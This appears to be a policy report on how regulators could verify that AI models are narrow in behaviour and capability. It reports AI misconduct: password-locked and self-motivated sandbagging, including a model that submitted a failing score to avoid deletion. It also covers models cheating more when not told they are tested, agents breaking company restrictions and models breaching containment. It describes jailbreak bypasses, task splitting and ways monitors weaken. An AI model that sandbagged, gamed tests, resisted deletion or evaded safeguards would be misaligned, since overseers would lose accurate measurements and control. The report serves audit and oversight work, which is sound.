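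Both models find an ordinary medical sentence fairly likely. Only L finds a sentence about rivers likely, so the ratio is large and the system rejects it. Emde and colleagues prove that

M(y | x) ≤ 2^(kN) · T · G(y)

The proof has two cases. If the ratio is over the limit, the system never returns y. If it is within the limit, L(y | x) is at most 2^(kN) · G(y), and the system has at most T chances to produce y, so the probability that it returns y is at most T · 2^(kN) · G(y). This bound doesn't depend on the prompt x, so an attacker can't raise it by rewording the request.

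Suppose a forbidden answer has ten tokens and the guide gives each one a probability of 0.01. With k = 2 and T = 1, the limit is 2²⁰ × 10⁻²⁰, or about one in 100 trillion.

The researchers tested the method on Shakespeare's plays, medical questions and computing news. They set k so that the system rejected 10% of good answers. At that setting, 95% of the off-topic test answers had a limit below one in 10 billion.

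A domain certificate reduces performance more because it has to cover the worst answer in the set. In the medical test, where L was Llama 3 8B, a certificate at one in 100,000 required rejecting 15% of good answers. The main model alone scored 73.4% on a medical benchmark. When an answer also had to pass the filter, the score fell to 66.7% with a certificate at one in 100,000, and to 47.7% at one in 10 billion. Few companies would accept a score of 47.7%, although the guide model alone would have done much worse than the combined system.

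The certificate is also weaker than it seems, because it limits the probability of each forbidden answer separately. There are so many ways to phrase an answer about geography that nobody can add up the limits for all of them, as Emde and colleagues acknowledge. A trillion forbidden answers with a limit of one in 100 trillion each could together have a probability of 1%. So the limit they suggest for a busy service that can tolerate one forbidden answer a year, one in a billion, doesn't by itself guarantee that rate. They also calculate the certificate on a sample of forbidden answers, since they can't list them all.

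An inspector can easily extend that sample by writing new forbidden answers and calculating their limits. Each limit depends only on the guide model, k, T and the answer, so the inspector doesn't need to attack the main model, or even run it. It is harder to confirm that the live service applies the filter.

The guide doesn't receive the prompt, so it also can't detect when a correct answer to one question is given in reply to another. Emde and colleagues give the example of a tax chatbot that correctly says a tax report is due "once a year", and might give the same reply to someone who asks how often to shower. Training the main model to restate the question would help. The guide may also fail to distinguish a sentence from its opposite, so the filter could let through bad advice that sounds like tax advice.

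### The filters on Claude Fable 5

Most providers want a general product with a few subjects blocked, and they rely heavily on classifiers to block them. In June 2026 Anthropic released one model under two names. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that Claude Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards, went to a small group of partners who defend software, while Claude Fable 5 went to the public with the strongest safeguards the company had used. Classifiers checked every request to Fable 5, and flagged requests generally went to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. At launch the classifiers blocked almost all biology questions, which Anthropic knew would frustrate legitimate users.

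It also set the cybersecurity classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, leaving what it calls a safety margin. A wide margin catches more dangerous requests but inconveniences far more people. Suppose a service gets a million requests a day, 100 of them dangerous, and its classifiers catch 99 of those but wrongly flag 4% of the rest. They would divert about 40,000 harmless requests a day. The 4% is consistent with Bansal's report, in *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 Ships Tiered Cyber Safeguards*, that fewer than 5% of requests to Fable 5 fell back to the weaker model.

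Within days the US government learned that Amazon researchers had bypassed the filters and got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. On 12 June it imposed export controls on both models. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended the models for everybody. It then found that weaker models, including Opus 4.8, could identify the same vulnerabilities, and concluded that the bypass had reached only into the safety margin. A new classifier blocked the technique more than 99% of the time but flagged more harmless coding requests, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

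The 99% figure applies to one known technique, after Anthropic had trained a classifier to catch it, so it is little evidence of how well the next one would be caught. Anthropic also wrote on 30 June that nobody had discovered a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour. Bansal reports that more than 1,000 hours of outside testing had failed to find one. This is fairly good evidence that such a jailbreak was hard to find, although the public had been able to use Fable 5 for only about three days by then. Anthropic thinks making any model completely resistant to jailbreaks is probably impossible.

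OpenAI's figures cover a wider set of attacks. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, up from 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra still did not refuse about one request in twelve. The figures seem to measure only the model's own refusals, so OpenAI's monitoring might stop some of those requests.

A regulator that treated every bypass as a failure would have to fail all these products, so it needs a way to measure how serious each bypass is. Anthropic is drafting such a measure with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The current proposal would score a jailbreak by how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many tasks it works for, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easy it is to find. The criteria are sensible, but a regulator shouldn't leave the scoring to the companies it regulates.

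Routing reduces the system's ability in a blocked subject only to the level of the weaker model. Here that model is Opus 4.8, which could find the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report, so an inspector has to test both models. Routing can also hide which model is answering. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, several independent organisations couldn't fully evaluate Fable 5 because it refused some of their prompts or passed them to Opus 4.8.

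One of the original safeguards was invisible to users. According to mkotlikov's *Fable 5 Considered Harmful*, it made Fable 5 less effective when someone asked for help building leading language models. Anthropic later told Fortune (2026) that it had made "the wrong tradeoff", apologised and decided to make the limits visible. An inspector could easily mistake a hidden limit like this for a lack of ability.

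### Splitting a task into harmless pieces

Even a classifier that judges every request correctly can fail to prevent a forbidden result. For example, a school chatbot might be forbidden to write pupils' essays. A pupil asks it for five facts about the Corn Laws, then for a sensible order to put them in, then for smoother versions of some clumsy paragraphs. An honest pupil might make any of these requests, but together they produce most of an essay. Allowing them defeats the rule, while blocking them makes the chatbot useless for ordinary homework.

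Hacking has a similar structure, because many of its steps are ordinary programming that the people who defend networks do too.

Splitting a task properly takes skill, so filters still stop people who don't know what to ask for. This protection will probably weaken, because an unrestricted open-weight model could plan the work and send only the hardest pieces to the restricted model.

Providers can respond by looking at more than one request at a time. OpenAI says Astra's safeguards are better at using context from across conversations, and that the model behaves more cautiously with accounts OpenAI considers higher-risk. Anthropic required Fable 5's users to let it keep their prompts and outputs for 30 days, which gives it a record to search for patterns. Neither company's measures help much if an attacker spreads requests over several accounts and companies.

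A provider can also block a subject so broadly that most of the pieces don't get through, as Fable 5's biology filters did at launch. This is effective, but it also prevents a lot of useful work. It would be harder to do the same for hacking without blocking much of programming.

Output lists largely avoid the problem, since acne prescriptions, for example, can't be combined into a computer virus. A domain certificate doesn't, because it limits each answer separately and would allow a series of answers that each belong to the domain, even if they combine into something outside it.

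### What remains underneath

In December 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute published tests of OpenAI's models without their cyber safeguards. Its *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes the target as a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts without human help. The fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing. Nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start, so a real company might be harder to break into.

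The institute warns that these results don't describe the public service, where the safeguards are on. But they show that a product can usually refuse to help with hacking while running on a model that is extremely good at it. An inspector who tested only the public product would learn how well the safeguards work, but not what would happen if they failed.

For many products, restrictions around the model are enough. If the tax assistant occasionally answers a chemistry question, the customer could have got the same answer from a general chatbot, so a regulator has little reason to demand more than decent filters. A wrong prescription could hurt someone, but Utah can still rely on its lists because the permitted outputs are few and pharmacies keep records of them. In both cases the company has to keep control of the system that applies the restrictions.

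Hosting the model also lets a company correct its mistakes. Anthropic could withdraw Fable 5 from every user at once and bring it back with a new classifier less than three weeks later. But when a hosted model can write freely and has a very dangerous ability, good filters only make misuse harder and rarer. A legislature might reasonably accept the remaining risk in return for the model's benefits, but it would then be permitting a general model with safeguards and shouldn't call it narrow.

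Restrictions around a model fail once the developer publishes the weights or somebody steals them. A thief with enough computing power to run GPT-6.2 Astra and train away its refusals could have something close to the model that broke into the institute's network. A legal finding that a system is narrow should therefore apply only to a particular service, and lapse if the weights are published or stolen.

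Restrictions on a public product also don't bind the company that makes it. Its staff may use the same model with fewer safeguards, as Anthropic's partners do with Mythos 5. The OpenAI agents that worked together to break the company's restrictions were running inside OpenAI, so filters on a public chatbot would not have stopped them. OpenAI has separate controls for GPT-6 Astra, including monitoring of everything the model does and an alignment evaluation that can block internal use. A law aimed at the dangers of internal use would have to cover these controls as well as those on public products.

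## Can an auditor show that an ability is absent?

One success proves that a model has an ability. If a model finds a flaw in a program when an auditor asks it to, its earlier failures no longer matter. But even a thousand failures don't prove that the ability is absent, because the next person may succeed with a better prompt, better tools or more patience.

This asymmetry makes it hard to show that a model is narrow in capability, because that is a claim about what the model can't do. An auditor can never fully prove the claim, but can try hard to disprove it and report exactly how hard they tried, which is often useful.

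### What a thousand failures prove

Suppose an auditor picks 1,000 requests at random from the kind that customers send, and the model never gives a forbidden answer. If each request has a probability p of producing one, the probability of seeing none in 1,000 independent requests is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰. The 95% upper bound on p is the value that makes this probability 5%:

(1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/1000) ≈ 0.003

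If an auditor runs 1,000 trials and gets no forbidden answers, the auditor can be 95% confident that the rate of forbidden answers is below about 0.3%. That rate would still allow up to about 3,000 forbidden answers in a million uses. The bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials, so showing with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a million would take about three million trials without a forbidden answer.

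Even at 0.3%, a user who kept asking would have an even chance of getting a forbidden answer within about 230 independent attempts.

The bound assumes that future requests will resemble the sample, so it doesn't hold when users deliberately search for a rare input that unlocks a forbidden ability. Che and colleagues point out that there are vastly more possible strings of 20 tokens than particles in the known universe, so nobody can try them all. If one of those strings reliably unlocked the ability, 1,000 random requests would almost certainly miss it. Once somebody found the string and posted it online, it would work for everyone who copied it.

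Random sampling is a good way to check that the tax assistant normally sticks to tax. But to check that a model can't help with a weapon, an auditor has to try to get it to help, as an attacker would.

### The ladder of elicitation

A capability evaluation measures the most a model can do on some kind of task. It needs a set of tasks, a way to mark the answers, rules about tools and attempts, and usually a human score for comparison. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes one that OpenAI built to test whether a model can work out why a biology experiment failed. Scientists with doctorates wrote up 52 laboratory procedures that they had used and that nobody could find online, with three questions on each. Twelve other experts answered one question per procedure to provide the human score.

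Like most evaluations in this field, the test uses harmless tasks that require skills similar to those needed to make a weapon, so the score never measures the danger directly.

Auditors can test a model with increasing effort, starting with plain questions, then using better prompts and tools, and finally fine-tuning the model. An auditor who stops at plain questions can get a badly wrong answer for trivial reasons. In *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren, 2025), 33 models took four standard tests. DeepSeek-R1, one of the best open-weight models of its time, came 31st. It scored 7% on multiple-choice science questions, where guessing would score 25%, because it kept running out of space before answering.

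Hobbhahn and colleagues say that their set-up for R1 was broken and that the exercise was only a proof of concept. But the mistake matters because they also propose that a regulator save money by not testing further any model that scores below about 65% on the opening test. R1 scored 50%, so a regulator who followed that rule would have classified it as lacking advanced abilities and stopped testing it.

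Refusals can mislead an auditor in the same way. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b scored zero on a set of questions about biological threats because it refused to answer them. After OpenAI trained the model to stop refusing and gave it further training in biology, it scored higher than human experts, who got about 20%.

### OpenAI's attack on its own model

That result comes from the most thorough published attempt to find the upper limit of a model's dangerous abilities. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, Wallace and colleagues tried to make it as good as possible at biology and hacking. They imagined an attacker with strong technical skills and a computing budget of at least $1 million, but without the means to train such a model from scratch. They used OpenAI's best reinforcement learning methods, which few attackers would have.

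The table shows roughly what each kind of effort added.

| Effort | Biology | Hacking |
|---|---|---|
| Training away refusals | Large gain on questions the model had refused | None, because the model never refused these tests |
| Web browsing | Large gain | Little, because browsing helped with only 4% of tasks |
| Further training on the subject | Some gain, but still below experts at finding errors in procedures | Slight gain, within the margin of error |
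| Several attempts, with the model choosing among them | None | Four percentage points at most |

The same methods greatly changed one result and barely changed the other, so an auditor has no standard amount to add to a plain test score to allow for a determined user. Wallace and colleagues think the hacking scores stayed low because the model was bad at managing long tasks in general. It misjudged time limits, misused its tools and gave up on promising approaches.

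More attempts would eventually help an attacker who can tell when an attack has worked. The researchers estimated that the model would need 367 tries at each problem to solve 75% of a set of professional hacking puzzles. Someone searching published code for flaws could make that many attempts, but someone trying to break into a live network unnoticed probably couldn't.

The retrained model scored one point higher than OpenAI's closed model o3 on one of the company's biology tests and lower on the others. In tests by the nonprofit SecureBio, it scored about the same as o3 on average, and 3 to 5 points higher than the open-weight DeepSeek-R1 with web browsing. OpenAI had already judged that o3 fell short of its "High" level of risk, at which a model could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. Before OpenAI published the weights, its safety advisory group reviewed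 the tests and concluded that gpt-oss also fell short of that level, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025).

This is much better evidence than a list of refused requests because it specifies an attacker and a budget and reports which methods failed. But it shows only that gpt-oss was less dangerous than a threshold, not that the model lacked dangerous knowledge. OpenAI also set the threshold, ran most of the tests and wanted to release the model, so a regulator would want somebody else to repeat the tests.

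There is less evidence on hacking. Without hints, the model failed in all five simulated networks OpenAI used. If those five were a random sample of similar networks, the formula above would rule out only success rates higher than 45%. Running the model many times in each network doesn't solve this, because the sample is still five networks.

Wallace and colleagues list other ways in which they may have underestimated the model. Their training data was fairly small and included no real, previously unknown software flaws, and their tools were simple. An attacker might also train the model on the biology texts that OpenAI had filtered out, though Wallace and colleagues suggest this might not help much. OpenAI had roughly halved several sets of biology texts in gpt-oss's training data, yet the model did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, a similar model trained on the full amount.

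### Altering a model to test its prompts

An auditor of a closed model usually wants to find out what users could get it to do with prompts. Searching for prompts gives only a lower limit on this, because an attacker may find a better prompt than the auditor did. Che and colleagues suggest applying the engineering principle that a building should withstand several times its expected load. An auditor can alter the model's weights or internal activations, which tests it more severely than users can with prompts.

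They tested this by running the attacks described earlier on 65 unlearned versions of Llama 3 8B. They made 64 of these by saving the model at eight points while applying each unlearning method, and other researchers had published the last one.

On 64 of the 65 versions, the better of two kinds of fine-tuning recovered at least as much as the best prompt attack. The AI Security Institute then supplied an attack that most of the team had never seen. Fine-tuning matched or beat that attack on 60 of the 65 versions.

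An auditor can use the two kinds of test together to estimate how well someone could score by prompting alone. For the RMU version, that score is probably between 34%, the result of the best prompt attack, and 57%, the result of the best alteration to the model. If a model still fails after fine-tuning, an auditor has fairly good reason to think that no prompt will work either.

Fine-tuning often recovers abilities that no known prompt can reach, so it would be unfair to fail a closed product solely because it scores high after fine-tuning. But an auditor could reasonably treat a high score as a reason to check how well the company protects the weights and to spend longer looking for prompts that elicit the ability.

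The upper end of the range is only an observed pattern, and it failed once with the known prompt attacks and five times with the new one. All 65 versions came from one small model, and versions saved at different stages of the same method are probably similar. Che and colleagues found the same tendency in nine models, most of which had been trained to refuse harmful requests, but those were also versions of Llama 3 8B.

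The computing required isn't a good reason to skip these tests, because the alterations took less of it than the leading searches for prompts. For six of the eight unlearning methods, a single training step on 64 examples raised the hazardous score by more than 25 percentage points. Toolkits such as *TamperBench* also let auditors run the same set of attacks on every model and measure how harmful and how useful each model is afterwards.

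### When somebody wants a low score

Low scores are even harder to trust if the developer or the model may be sandbagging. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) describes a contest that tested whether auditors could detect this. One team prepared five models. Two were password-locked, as described in the first section, and three did not sandbag but behaved oddly in ways that might arouse suspicion. A second team of three or four people had to identify the sandbagging models.

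The auditors spent 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying prompts and examining the models' internal activations. They classified only one of the five models correctly, missing one of the two sandbaggers and labeling all three honest models as sandbaggers. After another 80 person-hours, with permission to train the models, they classified two of the five correctly, which is still worse than guessing.

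But one of their methods, training a model on a single correct answer to a question from the test, restored the full performance of every sandbagger. It sometimes raised the scores of honest models too, so a higher score didn't prove sandbagging. Training on questions from other tests didn't restore the sandbaggers' performance.

To find out what a model can do, a regulator can train it a little and use the higher of the two scores. It doesn't need to know why the first score was low. Hobbhahn and colleagues recommend something close to this for the AI Act. They say the regulator's results should count if it uses the methods the developer reported and gets much better results than the developer did.

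That rule is too lenient for a law that rewards narrowness, because a developer could choose weak methods and report them honestly. The regulator should be free to use stronger methods. Hobbhahn and colleagues also expect companies to avoid low scores because customers would think less of the model, but an exemption for narrow models would weaken that deterrent.

Taylor and colleagues give no detection rates because the contest was small, with one team of auditors and ten models, including those in a practice round. Training may also work less well on a model whose own goals lead it to underperform than on a password-locked one.

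An auditor also needs correct answers to train the model on. In the contest, these came from a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.1, but no stronger model exists when the auditor is testing the best one. If the task is a step in making a weapon, writing out a correct answer creates the information that the law is meant to restrict.

In 2025 METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, had an AI review GPT-5's written reasoning for signs of sandbagging, or strategic underperformance. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) says the review helped METR conclude that GPT-5 was unlikely to be sandbagging. The review also caught many cases of cheating. OpenAI's answers to a checklist of questions also made METR more confident that its measurements weren't misleading.

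This was sensible, but it relied on a model that revealed its reasoning and a developer that answered truthfully. Written reasoning is becoming less dependable. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report for the AI Security Institute that many of the properties that let overseers catch a misbehaving model are weakening, some faster than they expected.

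### Models that suspect a test

A model may also underperform without anyone training it to. *Evaluation Awareness*, an article from the AI policy think tank IAPS, describes a model that worked out all the correct answers to a test but submitted a failing score to avoid deletion, although nobody had told it to preserve itself.

A model can only do this if it suspects a test, and leading models now often suspect one. When the AI Security Institute tested a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2, the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the institute's findings.

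That figure isn't a rate of sandbagging, because an alignment evaluation examines how a model tends to behave, not the most it can do. A model that considers whether it is being tested may still do its best. But an auditor can no longer assume that a model treats a test as ordinary work. Asking the model doesn't help much. IAPS reports that Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model, correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time in the institute's tests but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions.

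A more useful measurement would be how much a model's behavior changes when it suspects a test. In Anthropic's audits of Mythos 5.2, 43% of transcripts contained internal signs that the model treated the situation as a test and that this affected a real choice. The figure for Claude Opus 5.5 was 36%. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company says little or nothing about whether those choices became better or worse, or by how much.

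A small experiment with Claude Fable 5.2 suggests that the effect can be large. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave the model a task that it could cheat on, and it cheated in 34% of runs. When the prompt began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. The same line barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work very tentative, since it took a couple of days and this comparison used only one task.

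These results cast more doubt on claims of narrow behaviour than on claims of narrow capability. A model that behaves better when it detects a test could decline every off-topic question from an auditor but answer the same questions for customers. The auditor could compare the test results with records of real conversations, which the model is less likely to treat as tests.

To test for a capability, the auditor can fine-tune the model on the test itself. This worked on the password-locked models, but nobody has shown that it works as reliably on a model that underperforms to serve its own goals. For this reason, Apollo Research (2026), which evaluates models for signs of deception, argues that outside testers need access to a model's internal workings.

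### Running out of hard tests

To show that a model lacks an ability, an auditor needs a test that the model fails, and such tests are getting scarce. In January, METR (2026) wrote that its main collection of tasks had relatively few that the newest models couldn't do. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported for METR in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

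METR rates the difficulty of a task by how long people take to do it. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the November update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Long tasks take a lot of work to prepare. If two skilled people each had to complete 50 tasks of 40 hours, they would work 4,000 hours in total before anyone tested a model.

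Open-ended tasks also need human judges. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These failures are weak evidence that an ability is absent, because other judges might have found something useful in the designs, and a low mark doesn't show which part of the work the model couldn't do.

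This shortage matters little for a model that is supposed to know only about tax, because a school chemistry exam would reveal any knowledge of chemistry. It matters a lot for a block-list applied to the most capable general models, because the auditor needs tasks just beyond the level that the law considers dangerous and has to replace them as models improve. It matters even more for the Sanders-Casar ban on systems that beat people in most domains, because an auditor would need hard tests in all of those domains.

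Vanschoren (2025), in *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*, warns that fixed tests may also miss harms nobody foresaw and that expert attackers may get round them. He recommends adding human experts who search for failures, and monitoring a model after its release. Monitoring can catch what an audit missed, but only if the developer still controls the model.

### What no test can rule out

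Cryptographers have proved, under standard assumptions, that whoever trains a model can in some cases plant hidden behaviour that no efficient test will find.

The proof concerns somebody who sets out to deceive and has the skill to do it. It doesn't imply that ordinary models contain such hidden behaviour, or that an auditor can't find what a developer left behind by mistake. When a developer tries to remove virology and does it badly, a few steps of fine-tuning often expose the failure. Testing is therefore still well worth the money for honest developers.

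Testing alone, however large the budget, cannot clear a developer that might be trying to deceive the regulator. The regulator would also need penalties that deter lying and evidence of how the developer trained the model, such as training records and staff testimony.

### What an auditor can certify

An auditor can truthfully certify that, as of a stated date, testers had not found an ability after a stated amount of effort. For the chemistry example in the first section, a certificate might read: "In November 2026, two engineers and a chemist spent a month and $50,000 trying to get this version of the model to pass this exam. They used web search and fine-tuned the model on 200 solved problems. Its best score was 31%. Guessing would score 25%, and the pass mark is 60%."

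A second team could repeat that work, and a single passing result on the same budget would disprove the claim. The certificate should also list the methods the testers tried without success, because 31% after five different approaches is better evidence than 31% after one.

The testers' budget has to match the resources of the people the law is meant to guard against. If users can only type prompts, testers must at least search thoroughly for prompts that draw out the ability, and fine-tuning the model adds a useful margin. If the weights are public, or customers can fine-tune the model, the testers have to fine-tune it as well. Testing against the million-dollar attacker in OpenAI's study makes sense for biological weapons but would be excessive for a tax assistant that might answer chemistry questions.

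The date of an audit matters because the same weights can become more useful as people develop better tools and training methods. Hobbhahn and colleagues recommend updating tests, thresholds and procedures every six months, and six months would be a reasonable term for a certificate too. Nobody can withdraw published weights after a failed audit, so the auditor should use a larger budget and require a wider margin below the pass mark before the developer releases them.

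## What access would a regulator need, and how would it know the audited model is the one in use?

An audit certificate covers one version of one model. Testers need enough access to run their tests before issuing it, and a regulator who relies on it later needs evidence that the company is still running the tested version.

### What each check requires

| Access | What an auditor can check | What the auditor still can't tell |
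|---|---|---|
| Queries to the public product | Whether the product stays on topic | Whether the model or a filter is declining |
| Queries to the model without its filters | What prompting can draw out of it | Whether it is hiding an ability |
| Permission to fine-tune | Whether a removed ability comes back, and how fast | How the developer removed it |
| The weights | All of the above on the auditor's own computers, plus the model's internal workings | What the developer trained it on |
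| Training data and logs | What the developer left out, and how customers use the product | Whether the records are complete |
| Staff inside the company | Which other versions exist, and who uses them | Whatever employees conceal |

For the tax assistant, querying the model and reading a sample of customer conversations would usually be enough. Testing a claim that a model can't help with dangerous virology requires at least fine-tuning it. The company can run the auditor's training code on its own machines, so the auditor doesn't need a copy of the weights. This is safer, since attackers target evaluators too. METR disclosed that in 2026 one of its access keys for public models was stolen and its infrastructure was later probed, although it believes nothing sensitive was reached.

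If an auditor tests the model on the company's machines, the company may see the test. It could then record the questions and train the next version to fail exactly those.

To enforce some laws, a regulator would need access to a model before it is finished. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the final version could not have caught the Hugging Face hack, which arose much earlier in development. Early access matters much more for a law about what companies may build than for one about what they may sell.

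### What the EU can demand

The AI Office, which enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models for the European Commission, already has the formal power to get most of this access. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, obtain access to a model for evaluation and require a provider to reduce risks. In serious cases it can have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. According to WSGR Data Advisor, a law firm's blog, fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

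Under the European Commission's *Article 92*, the office may evaluate a model only if the information it has already gathered is not enough to judge compliance, or if it is investigating systemic risks, meaning large-scale risks from the most capable models. It must also consult the AI Board, where the member states are represented.

Once the European Commission has a reason to request access, its *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets it ask for source code, weights, the infrastructure that runs the model, and "all levels of access granted to employees". The list doesn't mention training data, though the phrase about employees probably covers it. The Commission can also make a provider switch off logging that would let the company monitor the evaluation.

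The Commission may appoint outside experts, but it must consider any contracts they have had with AI providers over at least the previous 12 months. The rule is reasonable, but it may count against the evaluators with the most experience of leading models, who mostly got it through agreements with the companies that make them.

So far the Commission has announced only requests for information. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the first went out on 24 August and that providers of models with systemic risk got extra questions. TIC's en la Web's *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026) reports more than 30 recipients.

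The office sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests about agents that had hacked outside organisations. Both companies had already volunteered documents, which the office judged insufficient (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, citing Euronews). Some lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption prevents the office from examining a company's own testing. By late November the office had asked about every case in which a model breached containment, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*.

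A Commission spokesman said in September that the Commission could recall models "in extreme cases" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). In an open letter, campaigners urge the EU to follow up its questions with evaluations, removals and fines (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). They also point out that the most demanding duties rest on what providers declare about themselves, and ask the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations.

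These powers apply to general-purpose models, so a company that says its model is too narrow to count could dispute the access an inspector needs to check that claim. A law that exempts narrow models would have to give the inspector access before anyone decides whether the exemption applies.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Leading developers have recently given outsiders close access by agreement. In early 2026, the companies in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* shared their most capable internal models and the models' unedited reasoning with METR, then approved which non-public facts it could disclose.

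In October Anthropic went further when *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a team from METR. The six evaluators have company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), and Anthropic can require them to redact some sensitive findings. It can't veto publication, Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*.

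A developer's right to redact an audit report can matter more than its lack of a veto over the report. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions about risk but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that publishing it could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose the redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material, and it listed which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

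A regulator could work with terms like these if it received the full report in confidence. But other scientists couldn't repeat the tests, which would make a certificate of narrowness much less convincing.

OpenAI began a pilot in November with four assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication delays, under terms set out in its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months studying whether models try to subvert their own training or controls. The team is allowed to explain publicly the limits on its work. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's internal alignment tests.

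OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he would grant "employee level" access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the pilot appears much more restrictive.

The voluntary arrangements are working, but they depend on the company's consent. The EU can compel companies to cooperate, though its powers are largely untried. The AI Office seems to want to combine the two approaches. It has worked on a system for scoring evaluators' qualifications and independence, and the European Commission's *Call for participants* announces a workshop on embedded evaluations in January 2027. One question for the workshop is when a provider may redact or delay a report, and for how long.

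### Is it the same model?

Even if the auditors get the access they need and the model passes, the company could serve a different one, perhaps because it made a routine update, switched to a compressed copy to save money, or wanted to give customers abilities it had hidden from the auditors. A regulator could use four methods to check that the model in use is the one it certified.

| Method | Rough cost | Maturity | Main weakness |
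|---|---|---|---|
| Fingerprint of the weights | Minutes of computing | Routine | Doesn't show which file a server loads |
| Protected hardware | Suitable chips and some loss of speed | On sale, but researchers have broken some versions | The company has physical access to the chips |
| Cryptographic proof | Minutes of computing per answer, for a mid-sized model | Research | Too slow to cover a busy service |
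| Statistical comparison | Thousands of queries, plus running the certified copy | Usable now | Misses rare or targeted swaps |

A fingerprint is a short string that a standard program, called a hash function, calculates from a file. Changing a single weight changes the whole string, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same fingerprint. A model with 70 billion weights at two bytes each takes up 140 gigabytes, and an ordinary server can calculate its fingerprint in a few minutes.

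If the weights are open, anyone can check a download against the certificate. Fingerprints also reveal swaps that no test of the model's answers would. For example, the model that Rosati and colleagues rewrote gave the same answers as before but relearned faster, and its file would have a different fingerprint. But harmless changes also alter the fingerprint, so each compressed or updated copy needs its own entry. If the certificate covers a system, the company must also fingerprint the instructions and filters.

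With a closed model, the inspector needs to know which model file the service is running. Protected hardware can provide evidence. The chip holds a secret key from its manufacturer. When the server starts, the hardware takes a fingerprint of the software it loads and uses the key to sign a statement containing that fingerprint. If the software checks the fingerprint of the weights before using them, the signed statement links the running service to the certified file. Nvidia has offered this kind of protection since its H100 chips.

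The inspector has to trust that nobody has extracted a key. In October 2025 researchers published an attack called TEE.fail that extracted keys from Intel and AMD server processors, using less than $1,000 of equipment and physical access to the machine. An AI company has physical access to its own servers, or can get it, so an inspector might also want seals on the machines or an independent data centre. The statement also covers only the servers that produce it, so the company could run another model on other servers and send some customers there.

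A company can use cryptography instead of a trusted chip to prove which model produced an answer. It first publishes a commitment, which works like a fingerprint and ties the company to one set of weights without revealing them. For each answer, it then generates a mathematical proof that those weights produced the answer from the question asked. Anyone can check the proof quickly without learning the weights.

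The proofs are slow to make. A research system from 2024, zkLLM, took up to 15 minutes to prove one pass through a model with 13 billion parameters. At that speed, proving the answers to all 3,668 questions in the WMDP test would take about 38 days. That might be acceptable for a single audit, and newer systems are probably faster, but proving every answer to every customer would be much harder. A proof also shows only that the company ran the test honestly, not that the test was well chosen.

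Statistical comparison needs far fewer resources. The inspector sends the same questions many times to the public service and to a certified copy, then checks whether the two sets of answers could plausibly come from one model. Stanford researchers did this in 2024 with 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models. Eleven gave answers detectably different from those produced by Meta's published weights. The test couldn't identify the causes, and compression is a likely innocent explanation for some of the differences.

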